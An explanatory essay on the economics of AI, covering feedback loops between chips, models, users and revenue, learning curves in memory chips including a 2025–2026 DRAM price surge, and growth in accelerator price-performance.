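# Learning curves, network effects and training efficiency as drivers of AI capability and adoption

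## How each layer of the AI economy drives the next

Artificial intelligence services such as ChatGPT run on large models, which are programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text, images and computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models on specialised chips and sell access to them. This AI economy has four layers: chips, models, users, and the revenue and research that feed back into the other three. Cheaper chips make models cheaper to build and run, better models attract users, and users bring in revenue, which the companies spend, along with investors' money, on more chips and research.

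Three mechanisms could explain the speed of this cycle. Manufacturers tend to make a product more cheaply the more of it they have already made, a pattern economists call the learning curve. A product may become more valuable to each user because others use it, which is a network effect. Researchers also keep raising training efficiency by finding ways to reach a given level of AI capability with less computation. The strength of each mechanism is much harder to measure than its existence is to show, because chips, models, users and revenue have all grown together for several years and would look related even if one did not drive another.

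### One improvement on its way round

Building a model and using it are separate activities with separate costs. Training is the long computation that produces the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and suppliers price it by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Different companies may handle training and inference. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which creators such as Anthropic train models, inference providers such as Microsoft's Azure run the computing clusters that serve them, and business customers pay by the token.

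Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrate most of this cycle. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers optimise the software that serves models to customers, and serving costs fell by 20 percent. In the same weeks, OpenAI cut token prices for two cheaper models, by 80 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Lower prices make it worthwhile to use models for more tasks, so use should grow among the company's billion or so active users. The added revenue then helps pay for chips and research, and engineers may be able to use the next model to cut costs further.

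Every step of that story is plausible, but OpenAI puts numbers on only some of them. A 20 percent fall in cost (what the supplier spends) cannot by itself explain an 80 percent fall in price (what the customer pays), so other savings or a lower margin must have contributed. The company also doesn't say how much the price cuts increased use. It lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of funds, so the last step, from revenue to chips, is only one of several ways to pay for chips.

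### Coupling strength

To compare such links one needs a common unit. Coupling strength is the percentage change in one layer's output caused by a one percent change in the layer before it, with all other inputs held fixed. Economists call it an elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how AI might speed up its own development, write it for an output Y and an input X as

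$$\varepsilon_{Y,X}=\frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}=\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}\cdot\frac{X}{Y}$$

Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Its owner makes the product 1 percent better, changes nothing else, and gains 12 users, a rise of 1.2 percent. The coupling strength from product to users is therefore 1.2. For large changes, the strength has to be calculated from changes in logarithms instead of percentages. With a constant strength of 0.8, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2 to the power 0.8, a rise of 74 percent.

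The strengths of the links in a chain multiply, because each link acts on the percentage change from the previous one. If 1 percent more chips makes models 0.8 percent better, and each percent of improvement brings 1.2 percent more users, then 1 percent more chips brings 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96 percent, more users. One weak link can therefore offset several strong ones. Multiplying also solves a problem with the model layer, where the meaning of "1 percent better" depends on the scale chosen. Squaring the capability score would double the strength of the link into the model layer and halve the strength of the link out of it, leaving the product unchanged. This is why Cunningham and colleagues can combine the links without settling on one true scale of capability.

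### A toy round trip

A feedback loop is a chain of links that returns to its starting point, and its strength is the product of the coupling strengths around it. If 1 percent more users bring 0.9 percent more revenue, this adds a third link to the two above. If the firm also spends a fixed share of revenue on chips at a fixed price, the closing link from revenue to chips has a strength of exactly 1. The loop strength is then 0.8 × 1.2 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

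Now give the firm 1 percent more chips from outside. After one trip round the circle they have brought in a further 0.86 percent, after two trips another 0.75 percent, then 0.64 percent, and so on. The additions shrink towards nothing, and their sum is

$$1+0.864+0.864^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.864}\approx 7.4$$

The loop has amplified the first push about sevenfold before it dies out. At a loop strength above 1 each addition would exceed the last, and the sum would have no limit. Near that border small differences count for a great deal, as a change in the third link alone makes plain:

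| Link from users to revenue | Loop strength | Total effect of a 1 percent push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 4.3 percent |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.4 percent |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 25 percent |
| 1.05 | 1.01 | no limit |

Few measurements in economics are precise enough to distinguish a loop strength of 0.9 from one of 1.0. The same arithmetic applies in climate science, where small uncertainties about physical processes grow into large ones about future warming, as the researcher Roe explains in a University of Washington account of work on climate feedback. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) describes a feedback loop in economics. When electricity is costly, Jones argues, banks and builders produce less, which makes power stations harder to finance and build. Goods that firms buy from one another make up about half of output, and a loop strength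 of one half gives a multiplier of 2.

The toy loop leaves out at least three things, one of which is time. The essay *Three types of intelligence explosion* ranks AI's feedback loops by delay. Software is the quickest because the only delay is training new models, and chip production is the slowest because it requires new factories. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If each trip around the toy loop took two years, it would take eight years to produce just over half of its sevenfold effect.

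The AI economy also has more than one feedback loop. Companies learn from usage how to improve a product (data feedback), and models assist researchers directly, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. In the simplest case, where the loops all pass through one layer, their strengths add, so several loops with strengths below 1 may together exceed 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares the combined strength of technological and economic loops with the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

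Finally, the toy model follows a single push, whereas chips and knowledge accumulate and keep yielding output. In an example from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1 percent per period. If output doubles by the time inputs reach 400, growth is still 1 percent. If output quadruples to 80, growth rises to 2 percent, and after the next such doubling of inputs it rises to 4 percent. Both cases contain the loop, but growth speeds up only in the second. In a system that accumulates, a strength below 1 therefore means that growth slows but doesn't stop. For growth to keep accelerating on its own, total strength must be above 1 with outside inputs held constant.

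### What the three drivers measure

None of the three drivers is by itself a link from one layer to the next. A learning curve relates unit cost to cumulative output, the total number of units ever made. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time that total doubles. A company that has made a million chips must make another million to get the first reduction and two million more to get the second, so a constant learning rate produces a steady yearly decline in cost only while output keeps growing. The curve also describes cost rather than price, and whether buyers see the saving depends on competition and on how scarce the product is.

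A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The natural way to measure this is to estimate how much more each user would pay, or how much more readily a new user would join, if 1 percent more people used the product and the product itself stayed the same. This is hard to do for chatbots because their makers replace the underlying model every few months. Growth in users is therefore weak evidence of a network effect, since people may be joining because the model has improved, not because others use it.

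Training efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability, and researchers usually report it as a rate per year. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, adopt an earlier estimate that it triples annually. A yearly rate is not yet a coupling strength, because it leaves out the research effort behind the gain. When efficiency grows at a steady pace, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort:

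$$\text{return to research}=\frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

If efficiency and effort (researchers and the computing they use for experiments) both triple each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If effort instead grew ninefold each year with the same efficiency gains, the return would be ln 3 / ln 9, or one half.

The same caution applies to most headline figures about AI. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. These are growth rates, and they do not show how much a 10 percent drop in chip prices would speed up model improvement.

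### Trend and response

OpenAI's figures illustrate how hard it is to tell whether computing capacity drives revenue or revenue drives capacity. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the company's finance chief, reports that capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Dividing the logarithm of the tenfold rise in revenue by that of the 9.5-fold rise in capacity gives 1.02, which looks like a coupling strength from computing to revenue. But the inverse, 0.98, could equally be read as the strength of the link from revenue to computing. The figures are consistent with influence in either direction, in both, or with a third factor, such as better models, driving both. Friar believes that more computing would have brought customers faster, which may well be right, but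 the parallel growth of computing and revenue cannot establish it.

For decades, it has been hard to tell from learning curves how much production experience itself lowers costs. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative output mostly grows exponentially. When it does, the yearly fall in cost equals the learning exponent times the yearly growth of cumulative output, and a learning curve fits the data no better than assuming that costs fall by the same percentage each year. Research spending also lowers costs, and *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a curve fitted to output alone credits production experience with savings that came from research. Cheaper goods also sell better, so part of the correlation reflects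 the effect of cost on output.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American records from the Second World War to separate the effect of production experience from other causes of falling costs. Wartime output depended on military needs and hardly on the price of weapons, and it rose and fell abruptly. Ford built its first M-20 armoured cars in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and was making far fewer by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling. When the analysis considered only experience, unit costs for more than 500 munitions products seemed to fall by 6.6 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Once it allowed for a trend common to all products, the figure was 3.7 percent. Across three sets of records, the trend independent of experience accounted for between a third and three fifths of the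 decline.

Experience does lower costs, but its true effect can be only slightly more than half of what a naive learning curve shows. That proportion is an average across very different products, and "experience" here includes any research that grew along with production, so it would be rash to assume the same proportion for AI chips.

AI markets offer few clean natural experiments. For token prices, Demirer and colleagues come closest by comparing day-to-day price changes among providers that sell the same model. They find that a 1 percent lower price is associated with slightly more than 1 percent more tokens used. This is an estimate of the short-run link between price and usage, rather than of a trend in either, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out effects of demand on price.

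### Shape and stability

The strength of even a well-measured link is known only over the range where it was measured. The link's shape is how its strength varies over that range. A constant link is equally strong at every level of input. The link between training compute and capability is close to constant. Cunningham and colleagues note that, across many orders of magnitude of compute, each multiplication by a given factor has added about the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

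Other links move in steps. Chip performance per dollar rose by an average of 49 percent a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An analyst with data from only one side of that jump would have misjudged the trend.

A saturating link weakens as it nears a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50 percent of the possible efficiency, research can at most double it. Bottlenecks have a similar effect. If two steps of training each take half of the computation, removing one entirely only doubles overall efficiency. Because such limits arrive eventually, Forethought treats accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve.

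Stability is a question about time: does the number estimated in one period hold in the next? The growth of newly sold AI computing power did not. It ran at roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has run at about 2.5-fold since 2024. Short records make such surprises hard to foresee even where the underlying relation never changes. Lafond and colleagues, in their study of 51 technologies, repeatedly took a handful of past years, made a forecast, and checked it against what followed. With steady growth in output, the expected squared error at a horizon of τ years, from m yearly changes, is proportional to

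$$\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the strength of the link. When the link is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead, and the second makes up two thirds of the total at ten years. OpenAI's figures for computing and revenue run from 2023 to 2025, so they contain two yearly changes.

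## Memory chips from 1974 to 2026: a learning curve and a price reversal

Economists have quarterly prices and shipments going back to 1974 for dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a processor is working on. This record is much longer than the one for AI companies. DRAM from different makers does much the same job, so a price change seldom reflects a change in quality. Every AI server also contains a lot of DRAM. In the 1970s and 1980s, each new generation of DRAM rapidly became cheaper after its launch, which made memory a standard example of the learning curve. But between October 2025 and September 2026, the price of a common DRAM chip rose more than fivefold.

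### Wright's law in numbers

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative output, a relation that economists now call Wright's law:

$$C = a\,Q^{-b}$$

Here C is unit cost, Q is the number of units made so far, and a is the cost of the first unit. The learning exponent b is the strength of the link: 1 percent more cumulative output lowers cost by about b percent. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by the same factor, so the learning rate is

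$$1-2^{-b}$$

A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Ten doublings multiply cumulative output by about 1,000 and cost by 0.8 to the power 10, or 0.107, a cut of about 89 percent. Most of the saving comes early: the first doubling saves 20 percent of the original cost and the tenth saves less than 3 percent, even though the tenth takes as much production as everything before it.

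Experience lowers the cost of making chips mainly by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that makers may have to discard as much as 90 percent of their output early in a chip's life, but less than 10 percent once they have more experience. If processing costs stay the same, raising the yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of a working chip by 89 percent, as much as the ten doublings above. Raising it from 90 to 100 percent would cut that cost by only a further 10 percent.

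### How Irwin and Klenow inferred cost

Before the 1990s, the learning rate usually cited for semiconductors was 28 percent. Irwin and Klenow traced this number to a 1979 US Commerce Department study, which used data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. The study compared the average price of integrated circuits with total output from 1964 to 1975. It combined all kinds of circuits, controlled for nothing else and treated falling prices as falling costs.

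For their own estimates, Irwin and Klenow used unpublished quarterly data from the consulting firm Dataquest on average selling prices and each firm's shipments. The data cover 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Each generation stored four times as many bits as the one before, from about four thousand on the 4K chip to about sixteen million on the 16M chip. The 16K chip came in two versions, so there are eight sets of estimates.

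No data on the firms' costs were available, so Irwin and Klenow worked backwards from price. They assumed that each firm chooses its output in view of what its rivals produce, which economists call Cournot competition. A firm with a large market share then has more reason to hold back output and keep the price up. Its marginal cost c, the cost of one more chip, follows from the price p, its market share s and the price elasticity of demand e:

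$$c = p\left(1-\frac{s}{e}\right)$$

With a demand elasticity of 1.8, a middle value from earlier research, cost is 44 percent of the price for a monopolist and 94 percent for a firm with a tenth of the market. If a market went from one seller to ten equal ones, the price would fall by about half even if cost did not change. In DRAM, a single firm usually launched each generation and later faced up to 20 competitors, so an analyst who drew a learning curve from prices alone could attribute to experience a price decline that came from increased competition.

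A firm that expects to learn from each chip it makes will count future savings as part of the return, and may at first sell below its current cost. Irwin and Klenow therefore took c in the formula to be current cost minus the expected value of those savings.

They also had to decide whose production counts as experience. Their measure gives full weight to a firm's own cumulative output and a separate weight to the output of other firms, at home (α) and abroad (γ):

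$$E = Q_{\text{firm}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{country}}-Q_{\text{firm}})+\gamma\,(Q_{\text{world}}-Q_{\text{country}})$$

Firms would learn only from their own production if both weights were 0, and all firms would learn equally from every chip, wherever it was made, if both were 1.

The learning rate averaged 20 percent and ranged from 10 to 27 percent across the eight cases. Changing the assumed elasticity of demand to 1.4 or 2.2 barely changed the average. The two weights averaged about 0.3, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from a chip of its own as from a rival's. Rivals together still contributed more, because they made far more chips. For a firm with a tenth of the world's cumulative output, a weight of 0.3 means that almost three quarters of its effective experience came from other firms. Nationality made no clear difference. Firms learned as much from a foreign rival's chip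 as from a domestic rival's, and Japanese firms, whose rise had alarmed American policymakers, learned no faster than others.

Experience making one generation of memory chips helped firms little in making the next. Irwin and Klenow found an economically meaningful benefit in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. When the 64K chip arrived, seven firms without DRAM experience entered the market and five established producers left.

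The 20 percent figure therefore describes only the falling cost of one kind of chip over a product cycle of three to five years, after which most of the learning starts again. Over the whole period, the capacity of a chip grew about 4,000-fold, and much of the accompanying fall in cost per bit must have come from research and new equipment.

### Later estimates and the definition of experience

Irwin and Klenow treated each generation of DRAM as a separate market, although most firms sold several generations at once. A maker of 1M and 4M chips has to consider whether selling more of the new chip will reduce sales of the old one. Siebert included this interaction in *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which used quarterly firm-level data for DRAM. With it included, the estimated learning effects were lower and competition among the firms appeared stronger.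 Siebert also found that firms learned more early in a chip's life than later, so a single learning rate may be too simple even within one generation.

A more recent estimate shows how much depends on the definition of experience. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported the prices and quantities of their orders. They left out memory chips, so their figures don't update the DRAM estimates directly, but their cost model follows Irwin and Klenow's closely. In a revision of February 2026 they report three learning rates from the same data:

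| What counts as a foundry's experience | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | 4.5 percent |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4 percent |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3 percent |

The differences come from latecomers' prices. When Chinese foundries began making 90-nanometre chips, they charged much less than the pioneers in Taiwan and Japan had, and their prices then fell slowly. They seem to have learned little if only their own production counts. The estimated learning rate is higher if they could also draw on what Taiwan and Japan had learned, which would explain their low starting price.

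Goldberg and colleagues prefer the 22.3 percent estimate, and the same pattern among latecomers in other countries supports their choice. But they can't rule out that governments subsidised the first years of production, which would also produce a low entry price. Some of what they count as learning across borders may also come from better lithography machines rather than from production, since one supplier sells these machines to foundries in several countries and they would have the same effect on prices.

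Prices can also be too low to indicate current cost. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that foundries in Taiwan would typically have charged 9 percent more if they had ignored the future savings from experience.

The DRAM and foundry estimates both imply that when a firm fills a large order for chips, other chipmakers' costs fall too. In the foundry data, a firm learns roughly seven times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit made abroad, but the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many units. An AI company that buys more chips may therefore help make its competitors' chips cheaper.

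### Why Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to separate

Moore's law was originally that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes a more general form, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law relates cost to production instead of time, but both laws can describe the same data.

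Suppose that cumulative output grows at a constant continuous rate g. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

$$C(t)=a\,\left(Q_0e^{gt}\right)^{-b}=a\,Q_0^{-b}\,e^{-bgt}$$

Cost now falls exponentially with time, at a rate m equal to b times g. Rearranged, this is the identity

$$b=\frac{m}{g}$$

or the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of output growth. The identity yields a value for b whether or not experience has any effect. If research alone lowered costs by 12 percent a year while cumulative output happened to grow by 50 percent, the calculation would still give a b of 0.32 and an apparent learning rate of 20 percent.

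The two laws make different predictions only when the growth rate of output changes. The table shows each law's predictions for a product whose costs fell by 12 percent a year while cumulative output grew by 50 percent.

| New growth of cumulative output | Yearly fall in cost under Wright's law | Yearly fall in cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| 50 percent | 12 percent | 12 percent |
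| 100 percent | 20 percent | 12 percent |

Under Wright's law, an AI company that buys more chips makes later chips cheaper, whereas under Moore's law prices fall at the same pace however many chips anyone buys.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six proposed laws by hindcasting, the kind of test on past data that Lafond and colleagues used. Across 62 technologies, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate.

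Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, then tested how well costs could be forecast from time alone. They modelled costs for 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average step plus a random shock, and part of each shock carries over into the next year. After rescaling, the forecast errors for very different technologies and horizons followed nearly the same distribution. Forecasters can therefore put realistic error margins around a cost trend without production data.

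Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law, basing each forecast on five yearly changes. The two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but there were few such forecasts. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence about cause, since a formula based on output could forecast slightly better even if output were mostly a stand-in for time.

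DRAM offers a better chance of separating them, because shipments of each generation rise, peak and fade within a few years. Each generation's cumulative output therefore grows fast and then levels off. If experience drives cost, cost should level off too.

Irwin and Klenow tested this by adding a time trend to their estimates. The average learning rate fell only from 20 to 18 percent, which suggests that experience mattered, but the results varied across chip generations. Five of the eight rates lay between 18 and 23 percent with the trend included. For the 1M chip, the rate dropped from 18.4 to 1.3 percent, and the time trend accounted for a fall in cost of about 9 percent a quarter. The rate for the 16M chip dropped from 16 to 6.7 percent, based on only 47 observations, and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 18.7 to 31.5 percent. The estimates are fairly good evidence of learning from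 production for the older generations, but for the newest three the data could not separate experience from the passage of time with any precision.

### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the recent price reversal to the first half of 2025, when the discontinuation of DDR4 and LPDDR4, two older types of DRAM, led to shortages. The price increases then spread to all general-purpose DRAM.

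DRAM revenue more than quadrupled in a year as prices rose. The market research firm TrendForce put industry revenue at $41.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and described suppliers' inventories as almost depleted in *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). By the first quarter of 2026, revenue had reached $97 billion. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 93 to 98 percent in that quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). Revenue reached $154.7 billion in the second quarter, with inventories at historic lows, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at more than $192 billion, up 24.5 percent from the second.

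Monthly prices repeatedly set new records. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a current standard type, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The benchmark 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached a record $27.50 in October 2026, 5.8 percent more than a month earlier. That is about $3.40 per gigabit, compared with $3.00 for the newer DDR5 chip in September. Makers have had far longer to learn how to produce DDR4, so differences in experience can't explain its higher price.

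Counterpoint's estimate for the third quarter of 2026, which became the best-known summary of the shortage, combines growth rates over two different periods. 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) reports that revenue rose 369 percent over a year, while the number of bits shipped rose about 4 percent over the previous quarter. TrendForce's figure for quarterly revenue growth is 24.5 percent, which, combined with the 4 percent rise in shipments, implies that the average price per bit rose by about 20 percent in three months.

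Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that revenue from flash memory (NAND), which stores data permanently, rose by around 400 percent over the year, while the number of bits shipped rose by 14 percent. The average price per bit must therefore have more than quadrupled.

### Scarcity, product mix and contracts

Demand for DRAM grew faster than factories could increase production. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips, but demand for conventional memory surged too. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, also need ordinary processors and the conventional memory that goes with them. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) cites Counterpoint data showing that the ratio of graphics processors to ordinary processors in AI data centres has fallen from 4:1 to 2:1. Most of the major new memory factories will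 not start production until 2028.

Such a shortage undermines Irwin and Klenow's method of inferring cost, because their formula holds only if firms can produce more when they want to. That was a reasonable assumption for their period, because the semiconductor industry used between 43 and 78 percent of its capacity from 1978 to 1992. When factories are full, the price depends on what buyers will pay for a fixed supply. Samsung had 38 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the average price was $1.90 per gigabit. With an elasticity of 1.8, the formula gives a marginal cost of about $1.50 per gigabit, although DRAM had earlier sold for 20 to 30 cents. If that estimate were right, Samsung's costs would have risen at least fivefold.

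Irwin and Klenow's data contain a smaller case of the same problem. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to cut output. This appears in the estimates as a rise of about 25 percent in Japanese producers' costs for 64K and 256K chips, though the agreement restricted supply and did not make production processes worse.

Changes in product mix can also move the average price. HBM sells for more per gigabit than other memory, with the newest version, HBM4, approaching $4, so a shift towards HBM would raise the average even if every individual price stayed the same. But the mix explains little of this rise, because HBM's share of revenue fell. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from conventional DDR memory rose by 500 percent. In the second quarter HBM prices were lower than a year earlier,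 according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, partly because HBM4 was late and the previous version had become cheaper. The contract price of the DDR5 chip, which product mix doesn't affect, rose more than fivefold.

Long-term contracts pull the average in the other direction. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports, citing TrendForce's research, that price caps in these contracts cover about half of all purchases. A buyer who needs extra chips at short notice may therefore pay well above the average. Contracts also affect when individual firms' prices change. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* attributes SK hynix's slow price growth earlier in the year to its long-term agreements. In the third quarter, SK hynix's prices rose faster than those of Samsung or Micron, and its revenue grew by 43 percent. Once the shortage eases, these contracts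 may keep prices up for a while.

### Did the learning curve fail?

A forecast of 2026 memory prices based on Wright's law would have been badly wrong, but whether the law failed to describe cost is a separate question. If cumulative output grew by a fifth over the year, a 20 percent learning rate would lower unit cost by about 6 percent, which is too small a saving to detect in a price that had risen more than fivefold.

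Profits are a better indication of what happened to costs. Samsung earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though its phone division lost money. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron will make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Profits this large would be impossible if costs had risen as much as prices. Some costs probably did rise, because raw materials became more expensive and manufacturers had little experience making new products such as HBM4. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that the learning curve was hidden by scarcity, not reversed. It cannot show whether costs kept falling at the old rate, because the quarterly market figures cover revenue, prices and shipments but not production costs.

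A saving in production costs that doesn't lower prices is of little immediate use to the companies that build AI servers, because the chipmaker keeps it. The shortage also weakened the link between demand and production experience. Measured in logarithms, shipments in the third quarter rose less than a fifth as much as revenue, so most of the additional spending went to higher prices and did not add to the production from which chipmakers learn. Over several years the link may be much stronger, because high profits give chipmakers the money and a reason to build factories.

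Prices are unlikely to come down soon. TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint expects them to stay high through 2027. The factories due in 2028 should bring prices closer to cost again, so buyers should see some of the savings that the shortage has hidden. But TechInsights reports a growing expectation that profit margins will settle above those of earlier cycles. If they do, memory makers would keep part of those savings even after supply catches up.

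## AI accelerators from 2016 to 2026: how much computing a dollar buys

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. It has many simple cores that work at the same time, while an ordinary processor has a few more powerful ones. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its rivals first developed for video games. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium.

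Accelerators, unlike memory, change too much from one generation to the next for a simple price per unit to be very useful. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. But it is roughly 200 times as fast, so Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on it buys about 37 times as much computing. Spread evenly over nine years, that is a gain of 49 percent a year, all of it from faster chips.

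### What a quarter's spending buys

A comparison of two chips ignores how many of each anyone bought. Epoch AI therefore also estimates price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar buys, for all the accelerators sold in a quarter:

$$\text{price-performance}=\frac{\sum_i \text{performance}_i\times\text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i\times\text{units}_i}$$

The calculations cover 24 chips. Performance is the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, in operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Accelerators can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring twice as high merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. Price is what the chip's first owner paid for it, excluding the rest of the server.

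This calculation gives the growth rate of 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year.

The growth came in a burst because average price-performance depends on which chips people buy. In late 2024, the GB200, the first widely sold chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, offered 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the older H100. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later. This shift raised the average, although the GB200 itself became neither faster nor noticeably cheaper. Once most buyers have switched, growth has to slow until the next generation arrives. By the last quarter of 2025, price-performance was rising by only 2 or 3 percent a quarter. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin,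 began shipping in 2026.

Export rules also affected the average. About a tenth of spending in 2024 went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, with roughly a third of the H100's performance per dollar. H20 sales dwindled during 2025. Price-performance rose 91 percent from 2024 to 2025, but would have risen 82 percent without the H20.

### More money or better chips

The amount of computing sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. In 2025 dollars, Epoch AI's figures add up to about $120 billion of spending in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 percent. With 91 percent more performance per dollar, computing sold therefore rose by a factor of 1.63 × 1.91, or about 3.1. The share of this growth that came from price-performance is a ratio of logarithms:

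$$\frac{\ln 1.91}{\ln 3.11}\approx 0.57$$

The same calculation for the previous year gives a very different split.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing sold | Share of growth from price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 | 15 percent |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.63 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 | 57 percent |

In 2024 buyers got more computing almost entirely by spending more. In 2025, 57 percent of the increase came from chips that provided more computing per dollar. These shares don't show why spending rose. Some companies may have spent more in 2025 because Blackwell chips were a better deal, in which case price-performance was responsible for more than 57 percent of the increase. Others might have spent the extra money anyway.

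The figures also do not give a usable coupling strength from price-performance to computing sold. Dividing the logarithm of growth in computing sold by the logarithm of growth in price-performance gives 6.5 for the first period and 1.8 for the second. A real response to better chips would be unlikely to weaken that much in a year. The first figure is high because spending tripled during the rush for computing after ChatGPT, when price-performance had barely improved.

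### Production experience or new designs

The H100 offers a rough check of whether accelerators follow a learning curve within a single product. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales estimates show cumulative output of the H100 and the closely related H200 rising from about 250,000 in mid-2023 to 2.1 million in mid-2024, slightly more than three doublings. At the 20 percent learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, unit cost would have halved, but the typical price fell 7 percent, from $30,000 to $28,000.

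That comparison is weak evidence about production costs, because Nvidia could sell every H100 it made and had no need to pass on savings. The manufacturer had also gained experience with similar production processes before the H100. For most other chips, Epoch AI assumes one price over the whole sales run, so a learning curve within a generation would not appear in its series.

A learning curve can also span generations of chips if output is measured in computing instead of chips. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, the price of computing fell by about 15 percent for each doubling of cumulative computing sold since 2022, but the rate differed sharply before and after the middle of 2024. Cumulative computing doubled about three times in the first part of the period and slightly less than three times in the second. Price-performance rose by 6 percent in the first part and 2.4-fold in the second,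 which gives learning rates of about 2 percent and 28 percent. Production experience can hardly explain such a difference, but the arrival of a new design can.

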